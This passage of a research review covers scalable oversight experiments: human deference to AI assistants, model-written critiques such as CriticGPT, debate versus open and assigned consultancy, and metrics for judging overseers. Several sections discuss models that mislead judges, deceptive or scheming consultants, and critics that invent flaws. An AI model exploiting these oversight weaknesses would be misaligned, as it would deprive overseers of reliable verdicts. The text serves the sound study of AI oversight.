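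The weighted votes are also consistent with people deferring to the assistant more on MMLU than on QuALITY. With the assistant, pooling four people's answers added only 2.6 points on MMLU but 9.2 on QuALITY. Without it, pooling added 8.8 points on MMLU and 1.4 on QuALITY. People who defer to the same model will often make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake they all share. But the assisted and unaided questions were different samples, which may explain part of the contrast.

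### What pure deference would score

To estimate how much of the gains deference could explain, suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4. On MMLU this was 57.2%, so k is about 0.43.

Now suppose the same person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else. If the model's accuracy is m, the combined accuracy is

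k + (1 − k)m.

With k = 0.43 and the model's score of 57.2% when asked directly, this comes to about 75.6%, close to the observed 75.4%. Deference alone could therefore produce the entire MMLU gain.

On QuALITY, the unaided score of 48.6% gives a k of about 0.31. Deferring to a model with 59.2% accuracy should then produce about 72%, almost 5 points below the observed 76.8%. The 72% estimate is probably too high, because people working unaided spent the full five minutes finding the answers they knew, while those with the assistant spent some of that time chatting. People may well have done better than they would have by deferring, by checking quotations against the story.

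The close match between the MMLU figures is weak evidence because it depends on which model score is used. Participants often asked the model to reason step by step, so its best score may be the fairer one. Deferring to a model with 65.6% accuracy would give about 80% on MMLU, more than participants scored, and deferring to one with 66.9% would give about 77% on QuALITY, almost exactly what they scored. Using the best scores therefore makes QuALITY appear to fit instead of MMLU. With only 100 questions per condition, chance alone could also shift each human average by a few points.

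The formula also assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. But people and models may find some of the same questions hard. If the model scored 67% on the questions the person knew and 50% on the others, its average would still be about 57%, but a person who deferred to it on the others would reach only 71.5% accuracy. The formula also assumes that people can tell what they know. That is reasonable for MMLU, where their unaided confidence was close to their accuracy, but less so for QuALITY, where their confidence was about 10 points below their accuracy.

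Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that people used this strategy. Someone who knows none of the answers, but questions the model well enough to find and correct 43% of its mistakes without ever rejecting a right answer, would also score 75.6%. We can't tell these two people apart by their scores, although the difference between them matters a great deal for oversight.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to record what each person believed about each question before the chat began. This wasn't possible in the 2022 experiment because people answered different questions with and without the assistant. Recchia and colleagues did record prior beliefs in their later experiments, where people with an assistant failed to beat the model alone.

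### Deferring to a better model

Selective deference looks better and better as the model improves. This table keeps k at 0.43 and applies the formula to 1,000 questions:

| Model's accuracy | Score with deference | Model's errors | Errors the person catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 75.6% | 428 | 184 | 244 |
| 80% | 88.6% | 200 | 86 | 114 |
| 90% | 94.3% | 100 | 43 | 57 |
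| 95% | 97.1% | 50 | 21 | 29 |

In every row, the combined score is higher than the model's, and the person catches 43% of the errors. But the person catches errors only on questions whose answers they already knew, however accurate the pair becomes. Scalable oversight is supposed to provide a method for the other questions.

Holding k fixed is also too optimistic. As Recchia and colleagues point out, future models are likely to have more complete factual knowledge, so people will less often know something the model doesn't. The remaining errors will tend to be on questions few people can answer. If the person knows only 10% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model with 95% accuracy, their combined accuracy is 95.5%, and 45 of the model's 50 errors go uncorrected. One could still truthfully report that the person and the model together outperformed either one alone.

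The problem would also affect training if developers used these answers to improve the model. Where the person had deferred, the new label would be the model's old answer, so training on it would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

A larger study with newer models suggests that people don't even defer efficiently. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Its main experiment recruited 650 people, some of whom answered each question alone before they could chat about it. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Under the formula's assumptions, selective deference should never score below the model. Chang and colleagues found that people often asked their questions ambiguously, whereas GPT-4o alone received the full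 question and all the options.

People using the weaker Llama-3.1-8b did no worse on mathematics than the model alone, partly because they sometimes noticed its mistakes. Across all subjects, GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone. It shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbot from the start and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the assisted score on each question from the two numbers used in the deference formula, how often people got it right alone and how often the model did. Their linear prediction correlated with the actual scores at 0.63 when people went straight to the chatbot and at 0.55 when they answered alone first. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since each question had a limited number of conversations, but the conversation itself probably made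 a difference too.

Participants deferred to the model most visibly on the questions they found hardest. In the pilot studies, most participants found college mathematics too difficult and tended to accept the model's first answer without much discussion. Chang and colleagues therefore put only two college questions in each set of twelve.

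## Model-written critiques as help for evaluators

In the chat experiments, a person who found a question too hard could accept the model's answer. With critique assistance, the person is given an answer to judge, and the model points out possible flaws in it. If the answer is a summary of a story, for example, a critique might say that the summary never mentions that the story is set in a video game. The person then rereads the text to decide whether the objection is right and how much it matters.

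Model-written critiques may help evaluators because checking an objection should take less skill than finding it. A programmer who would never have noticed a bug may be able to confirm it quickly once someone points to the line. A critic that is often wrong can therefore still be useful if people can recognise its false objections. If they can't, they end up deferring to the critic instead of to the model that wrote the answer.

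### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people evaluate summaries of one aspect of a text, such as its setting. They fine-tuned a single language model to write and criticise these summaries, using examples from hired labellers.

In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries. Labellers wrote the others, sometimes doing their best and sometimes deliberately including a flaw that was hard to notice.

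Labellers who were shown model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The number of minor flaws they found rose most, but the number of serious flaws rose too. However, labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so part of the increase could come from people accepting whatever the model offered.

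The planted flaws are a better test, because the labeller who wrote the summary knew what was wrong with it. Other labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of objections valid with help and 73% without. Labellers with help raised more objections, so they also raised more invalid ones. The reported averages imply about 0.39 invalid objections per summary with help and 0.23 without. Every summary in this part of the experiment contained a flaw, so the results don't show how often critiques would turn people against a sound summary.

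The task was also fairly easy for people, who needed at most about ten minutes per summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that gains on an easy task might not carry over to hard ones. Their critique model was trained on data from the same pool of labellers it later helped, so it may mostly have made them more careful at something they could already do.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

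A critic is less useful if it leaves out flaws that the model can detect. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (estimating whether an answer contains any flaw), and critiquing (describing a flaw in words). They put all three on one scale by using each to choose between two answers from the same model:

- G is the average quality of an answer when nobody chooses between the two.
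- D is the average quality when the discriminator picks the answer it considers less likely to be flawed.
- C is the average quality when the model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious and valid each critique is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

If D is greater than G, the model can recognise some of its own poor answers. If C is greater than G, its critiques help someone choose a better answer. The difference D − C matters most for oversight because it estimates how much the model can detect but doesn't convey to the person.

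On summaries, the models' ability to recognize flawed answers (D) was greater than their ability to critique them (C), and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. D was also greater on logic puzzles, but C was greater on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. Overall, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models close the gap.

A developer could respond to a gap by using the discriminator's score directly, but then people couldn't check the reason for the score, which critiques were supposed to let them do. If the developer relied on critiques alone, the model would face no penalty for flaws that it can detect but not describe. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives a related example from debate, in which a model has to argue for the most likely next word in a document. The model's best guess may depend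 on many statistical patterns that it can't put into words, so training could reward it for choosing a less likely word that is easier to defend.

The gap is only a rough measure of what the critic leaves out. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor, and mark a summary down without detecting any particular flaw. The human ratings used to measure quality are also unreliable, since the main experiment showed that labellers miss flaws.

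More encouragingly, larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think this would always be true, and they didn't know whether it would still hold after reinforcement learning.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied critiques to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review programs written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF with contractors' ratings of the critiques.

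Contractors can't easily rate a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the program. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid them to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered program, knowing which bug a good critique should mention.

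McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones that a contractor had already caught in ChatGPT's output. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own reviews, spending about 50 minutes on each. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, but also to contractors not always knowing the relevant software libraries.

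The bugs that matter most for oversight are natural errors that reviewers miss, and neither set contains them. The inserted bugs were hard to find, but people had added them deliberately, and CriticGPT had trained mostly on bugs of this kind. The natural bugs were included only because someone had already found them.

In another check, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that contractors had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference is hard to interpret because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and reviewers may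 have believed some objections that were wrong. Still, the first contractors had clearly missed real problems.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, but also something false or trivial. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

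reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Raising λ selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training, and finding out was too expensive because they would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately for each one.

In the assisted condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. On natural bugs, their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they seem to have mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, which is useful but can't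 recover bugs that CriticGPT missed.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would lead to better models, but they didn't test this by training a model on the reviews. They warned that critics could introduce consistent errors into the labels, which might make training worse. Later experiments that train a critic together with the model it criticises test more directly whether critics improve training.

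### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose a proof goes wrong at step 3, and a judge rejects it because of a supposed error at step 7. The verdict matches the answer key, so the judge's answer counts as a success in an experiment that scores only verdicts. But the judge hasn't understood the proof, and will probably reject a sound one that contains a similar step 7. A judge can also judge every flawed solution correctly by rejecting everything. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers can be more confident that an oversight method will work on harder problems if they know which errors its judges identified.

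Few datasets record those errors, because experts need a long time to find and describe them. The published version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five that do. The datasets cover medical exam questions, graduate-level science, mathematics, Python programs, and a mixed set on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts have checked, with notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. An experimenter can therefore score a judge's verdict separately from the reason given for it.

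Recchia and colleagues first tested models without a human judge. They scored the models' verdicts by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sound solutions the model accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are sound. They scored the models' reasons by how often the model identified the error the expert had described. The table gives the best model's score on each task, and scores in the same row may come from different models.

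| Material | Verdict, best model | Error identified, best model | Verdict, human experts | Error identified, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 80.4% | 0.548 | 34.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.799 | 69.1% | – | – |
| Mathematics | 0.872 | 87.4% | – | – |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.970 | 76.8% | 0.890 | 59.6% |
| Python arguments with the right verdict but a wrong reason | – | 40.1% | – | 26.4% |
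| Law, by sentence | 0.901 | 81.9% | 0.907 | 58.7% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.903 | 86.6% | 0.921 | 86.7% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.936 | 81.9% | 0.940 | 84.6% |

F1 scores aren't directly comparable with percentages, and they can make a model look better than it is. Half of the science solutions are sound, so a model that accepted everything would score 0.67, not far below the best model's 0.799. Comparing models with one another is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the actual error. If only verdicts had been scored, the three would have seemed roughly equal as critics.

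The hardest cases are the Python arguments that correctly classify a program as working or broken but give a faulty explanation. Even the best model identified the flaw only 40.1% of the time. This is a bad sign for protocols in which a judge reads a model's argument, since a correct conclusion seems to make faulty reasoning harder to notice. But human experts managed only 26.4%, so some of these cases may be ambiguous rather than difficult.

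A Claude model judged whether each stated error matched the expert's description, and it may have favoured some styles of explanation. People or models had deliberately inserted some of the flaws. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. The human scores for medicine came from one clinician, so they probably understate what a group of doctors could do.

### Evidence, verdicts and over-reliance

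Later studies of human raters tested kinds of help other than critiques, and examined what happens when the model giving the help is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI rater that could search the web was right on 87.7% of them, while individual people were right on 75.1%. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the human vote otherwise raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

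Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's work and compared them with a tenth group working alone. On the 280 sentences, accuracy was significantly higher only for the group that saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for raters working alone. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the group scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. When the verdict was wrong, it scored 64.0%, no worse than the 61.5% for raters working alone.

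Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together scored even higher when the AI was right, at 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing two opposing AI arguments side by side, a minimal form of debate, didn't mislead raters, but it didn't help them either.

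The result for evidence is plausible, since a quotation from a web page can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. But the result is not very secure, because nine kinds of help were tested and a p-value of 0.023 would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Using votes from evidence-assisted raters on the low-confidence sentences later raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, but those raters came from a pool that had been practising since the unaided votes. When Jain and colleagues tested the pool again, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

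Another way to help evaluators is to show them several possible answers, so that they have to choose between them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point gain on those it got wrong was not significant. Raters tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct.

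Xu and colleagues also had the model divide questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This seemed to help with reading comprehension and fact-finding, but the figures are very uncertain because there were at most about 30 questions from each source. It didn't help at all with detecting deception. For example, given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

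In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reported a larger study with 416 raters and 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour. They measured human accuracy separately on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, q₁ is human accuracy where the model is right and q₀ is human accuracy where it is wrong, then overall human accuracy is

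a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀.

Only q₀ measures how often people could correct the model. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. In another, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers. Each answer is the majority or most common vote of three raters. The q₁ values below are derived from the study's other figures.

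| Help | Human accuracy where the model is right (q₁) | Human accuracy where the model is wrong (q₀) | Overall human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With Gemini's help, people became more accurate overall but much less able to correct Gemini's mistakes. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters got about 500 right, while raters who saw its candidate answers got only about 280 right. Reporting only the accuracy of assisted people would have hidden this loss.

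Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause and effect. The assistants also had no web search, unlike the models used for comparison on two fact-based datasets, so poor help may explain some of the harm on those datasets. Still, offering alternatives didn't prevent deference. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's leading answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though the display didn't show which answer Sonnet preferred. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, unaided raters gave the right answer 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks.

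## Comparison conditions and measures of success

How useful a protocol looks depends on what researchers compare it with, and they disagree about which comparison is fair. A judge who answers 75% of questions correctly with a model's help may do much better than without it, but still worse than someone who copies the model's answers. The scoring method also matters, because most answers from a capable model are right and a judge can reach high accuracy by approving all of them.

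### The baselines

In direct answering, the judge answers the question with no help. A protocol helps the judge only if it improves on this score. When an experiment hides a text from the judge, this baseline has two versions, one without the text and one with all of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They would consider it strong evidence for debate if judges scored significantly higher with debate than in the first version, or even matched the second.

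The model's own accuracy is also a baseline. If a protocol scores lower than the model alone, the judge would have been more accurate by copying the model's answers.

In consultancy, a single model argues to the judge for one answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. The two forms differ in who picks the answer. In assigned consultancy the experimenters pick it, and it is wrong half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023, for debates about a text the judge couldn't read. Kenton and colleagues had the consultant argue every question twice, once for each answer. They wanted to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

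In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose itself. Kenton's group describes the 2022 chat experiment as close to this. Much ordinary use of AI is also close to it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues add a more basic condition, in which the judge sees the problem and the model's proposed answer but no argument for it. They consider this the closest match to an ordinary AI judge in RLAIF.

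| Baseline | What the judge receives | What a higher score than the baseline shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question | The help was useful to the judge |
| Answer without argument | The question and the model's answer | The arguments helped, beyond the answer itself |
| Model alone | There is no judge | The judge did better than by copying the model |
| Assigned consultancy | Arguments for an answer that is wrong half the time | The protocol protects the judge better when the model may be arguing for a falsehood |
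| Open consultancy | Arguments for the model's own answer | The protocol improves on listening to the model as it normally behaves |

A debate also uses more computation than a consultancy, because two models speak instead of one. Elasky's group also ran consultancies with two independent consultants to check whether this explains any advantage for debate.

### How the same judge scores 90% and 50%

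Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts whatever it argues for. The judge scores 90% in open consultancy and 50% in assigned consultancy. If the judge scores 80% with debate, debate is 10 points worse than open consultancy and 30 points better than assigned consultancy.

The formula from Shi's study explains the difference. With a for the model's accuracy, and q₁ and q₀ for the judge's accuracy when the model argues for a right or a wrong answer, the scores are

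open consultancy: a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

assigned consultancy: (q₁ + q₀)/2.

A judge who always accepts has a q₁ of 1 and a q₀ of 0. This judge scores 90% in open consultancy, where q₁ has 90% of the weight, but 50% in assigned consultancy, where q₁ and q₀ have equal weight.

Neither total is enough to decide which protocol a developer should use for training. Suppose the debate judge is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model's own answer is right, and the model gets 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong. The judge who always accepts approves all 100 wrong answers. The debate judge approves only 20 of them but also rejects 180 right answers. Debate produces twice as many mistakes, yet it is the better source of reward if approving a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

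In practice q₀ also differs between the two forms of consultancy. A model that chooses its own answer is mostly wrong on hard questions, where the judge is likely to struggle too, while a model assigned an answer at random also has to argue for wrong answers to easy questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why their judges were less accurate when an open consultant was wrong than when an assigned one was.

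Open consultancy also produces few wrong answers to study. In the 2024 experiments, the model chose correctly on 88% of questions about a hidden text and 84% of text questions where nothing was hidden. Each task had 128 questions, so the judge had only about 15 or 20 mistakes to catch in an average task.

### Roger's case for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with open consultancy. He described assigned consultancy as a one-round debate with one side removed at random. It will almost always do worse than debate, so beating it proves little. Since open consultancy is simpler than debate, he thought anyone proposing a debate protocol should check that it does better than open consultancy.

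Roger was considering a trained model, possibly one scheming against its overseers. During training, the model picks a side and argues for it, and its reward is the probability the judge then assigns to that side. After training, the user takes the side the model picks as the answer. The model doesn't have to be honest for this to work. If the truth is easier to argue for, a model that maximizes reward will argue for it.

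Let c₁ be the probability that the judge accepts the model's best argument for the correct answer, and c₀ the probability that the judge accepts its best argument for the wrong one. In assigned consultancy, someone who follows the judge's verdict will be right with probability

(c₁ + 1 − c₀)/2.

This accuracy is better than chance whenever c₁ is greater than c₀. For example, it is 60% if c₁ is 0.9 and c₀ is 0.7. With the same judge, an open consultant trained to be as convincing as possible always argues for the correct answer, because the judge is more likely to accept it, so the user is always right.

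It does the same for a modest disadvantage. If c₁ is 0.7 and c₀ is 0.9, assigned consultancy gives 40%, and the open consultant is always wrong. Roger answers that if people knew the judge couldn't tell good justifications from bad ones on some question, they shouldn't consult an AI about it and could toss a coin instead. But people may not know when a judge has this problem.

Roger also described situations where open consultancy could beat debate. In one, the persuasiveness of arguments varies a lot from question to question, in ways the model can't predict, and true answers are only slightly more persuasive on average. The winner of any particular debate is then close to random, but a consultant does best by arguing for the truth every time. In another, the answer depends on a long calculation. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, since half the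 time the result will help its opponent. An open consultant can calculate first and then choose its side. Roger gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

### Testing against a model that misleads

Akbir Khan, who has run debate experiments, replied that nothing in consultancy makes the truth more convincing. He could write plausible arguments that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept it. A debate judge sees both and can choose only one. Persuasiveness therefore depends on the protocol. In consultancy, c₁ could easily be lower than c₀ even when the same true answer would win a debate, and a deceptive open consultant would exploit every such case.

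Roger agreed that debate would probably work better in practice with very capable models, because it matters how debaters answer each other's arguments. He also conceded he might have overstated the advantage of open over assigned consultancy. But he thought only experiments could show when and on which tasks this begins to matter.

Another researcher, who had used the 50/50 design, defended it for measuring protocols, though not for answering real questions. Because the assigned consultant is wrong half the time, a judge can't score well just by deferring to it, and differences between protocols are easier to detect. With 200 questions, an assigned consultant argues for 100 wrong answers, while a 90% accurate open consultant argues for 20. This researcher thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

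The defence is strongest when the models are mostly honest. Scalable oversight is meant to work on models that might mislead their judges, and an experiment where the model nearly always tells the truth provides little evidence about whether it does. An overseer may do well in such an experiment only because the model happened to be honest.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton's group scored open consultancies that differed slightly from the ones Roger had proposed. The group took its assigned consultancies and kept those where the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, so the model never chose a side in order to convince anyone. In an online discussion with the group, Roger said he saw open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes and didn't expect it to catch the model's own mistakes. The group said it scored the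 judge's verdict to learn what feedback the consultant would receive in training. Roger most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and then checks whether it starts arguing for answers it believes are wrong.

The two baselines seem to suit different claims. A developer who wants better rewards for a mostly honest model has little use for debate if it loses to open consultancy. If the claim is about a deceptive model, open consultancy with today's models is too easy for the judge. But assigned consultancy is easy to beat even then, and Kenton and colleagues called it a weak baseline. Reporting q₁ and q₀ separately would avoid much of the dispute, since readers could work out the score for any share of wrong answers they consider realistic.

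### Performance gap recovered

Raw gains are hard to compare between tasks, because 10 points mean more when the best possible gain is 15 than when it is 50. Performance gap recovered expresses the gain as a share of the distance from a baseline to a ceiling:

(protocol score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

A value of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, 1 means the protocol has reached the ceiling, and a negative value means the protocol does worse than the baseline.

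In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the assistant raised people's MMLU score from 57.2% to 75.4%. This closed 18.2 of the 32.8 points between people alone and the expert estimate of 90%, or about 55% of the gap. If the baseline is instead the model's best score of 65.6%, people with the assistant closed 9.8 of 24.4 points, or about 40%. The next table gives the same calculation for other baselines and for QuALITY, where the ceiling is 93.5%. The last row uses the earlier estimates of how people would score if they deferred selectively to the model's direct answers.

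| Baseline | Gap recovered, MMLU | Gap recovered, QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 63% |
| Model, asked directly | 55% | 51% |
| Model, best condition | 40% | 37% |
| Selective deference (estimate) | −1% | 22% |

These figures all describe the same participants and answers. The first row shows that people gained considerably from having the assistant. The last row is more relevant to oversight because it comes closest to measuring what people added by judging the assistant's answers. It is also the least certain, since it depends on the assumptions behind the deference formula.

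The share of the gap recovered also depends on the ceiling. If the true expert score on MMLU were 85%, people with the assistant would have recovered 65% of the gap between their unaided score and the expert score, but if it were 95%, they would have recovered only 48%. The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. With a baseline of 88% and a ceiling of 90%, one more correct answer in a hundred adds 50 percentage points to the share recovered.

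### When most answers are correct

In some experiments the judge accepts or rejects a model's proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues used this design on programming problems, where their strongest model solved 73.7% of the problems by itself. A judge who approved every answer from a proposer with that accuracy would also be 73.7% accurate, without noticing any mistakes.

They therefore report macro-F1, which extends the F1 score used in *FindTheFlaws*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of approved answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the judge approves:

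F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score for correct answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so it is low whenever either share is low. A second F1 score does the same for wrong answers, using the share of rejected answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, so wrong answers count for half of it however rare they are.

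The judge who approves everything has a precision of 0.737 and a recall of 1 on right answers, so the F1 score for right answers is about 0.85. The F1 score for wrong answers is 0, because the judge rejects nothing. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.42.

Elasky et al. also advise against using accuracy because a protocol can change how readily the judge accepts a proposed answer. One-sided arguments make judges more likely to agree with the proposer. When most proposed answers are right, this alone can raise accuracy, even if the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong.

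But macro-F1 also depends partly on how often the judge says yes. The Matthews correlation coefficient corrects for this better. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge approves, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it approves. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 when every verdict is correct, −1 when every verdict is incorrect, and about 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. For a judge who always gives the same verdict the formula divides zero by zero, and by convention the result counts as 0. Here are three imaginary judges, each with 737 right answers and 263 wrong ones to assess:

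| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 737 | 0 | 73.7% | 0.42 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | about 368 | about 132 | 50% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Checks the answers | 537 | 200 | 73.7% | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The first and third judges have the same accuracy, but only the third is useful as an overseer. Macro-F1 clearly separates them. However, it also ranks the coin-tosser above the judge who approves everything, although neither can tell which answers are right. A small gain in macro-F1 could therefore come from a protocol that only makes the judge reject answers more often.

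The Matthews correlation also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If half the proposals were right and the third judge made errors at the same rates, its coefficient would be 0.49 instead of 0.44. Macro-F1 changes more visibly. Elasky's group also used logic puzzles, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, and a judge who approved every answer to those would get a macro-F1 of about 0.38. Comparing scores across tasks therefore requires knowing what an inattentive judge would score on each.

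### Calibration error

Accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation do not measure how sure the judge was. Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives good calibration as one of the aims of debate, because a judge who knows when to be unsure can avoid serious mistakes. For example, an overseer could hold back the doubtful verdicts and send them to someone else.

Calibration error, which Bowman's group reported for the 2022 experiment, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers compute it over groups of verdicts with similar confidence and give larger groups more weight. Suppose a judge gives 600 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

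A low calibration error doesn't show that the judge can recognise mistakes. A judge who approves every answer from the 73.7% accurate proposer with 73.7% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The measure is useful only alongside another that shows whether the verdicts distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Underconfidence on some questions can also hide overconfidence on others in the same group.

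### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues against measuring the judge at all. It argues that if the judge's verdict will serve as a reward, researchers should measure how much more reward a model would get by telling the truth than by lying.

The main counterexample is a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. In a trial on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would be more accurate than most real protocols with a weak judge. Yet it involves no oversight, because a model that decided to lie would be rewarded just as much.

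The agent score difference compares two runs on the same question. In one, the model argues for the true answer, and p₁ is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and p₀ is the probability the judge then gives to the false answer. The difference is

log p₁ − log p₀.

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive value means that a model does better by telling the truth than by lying. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is 0.

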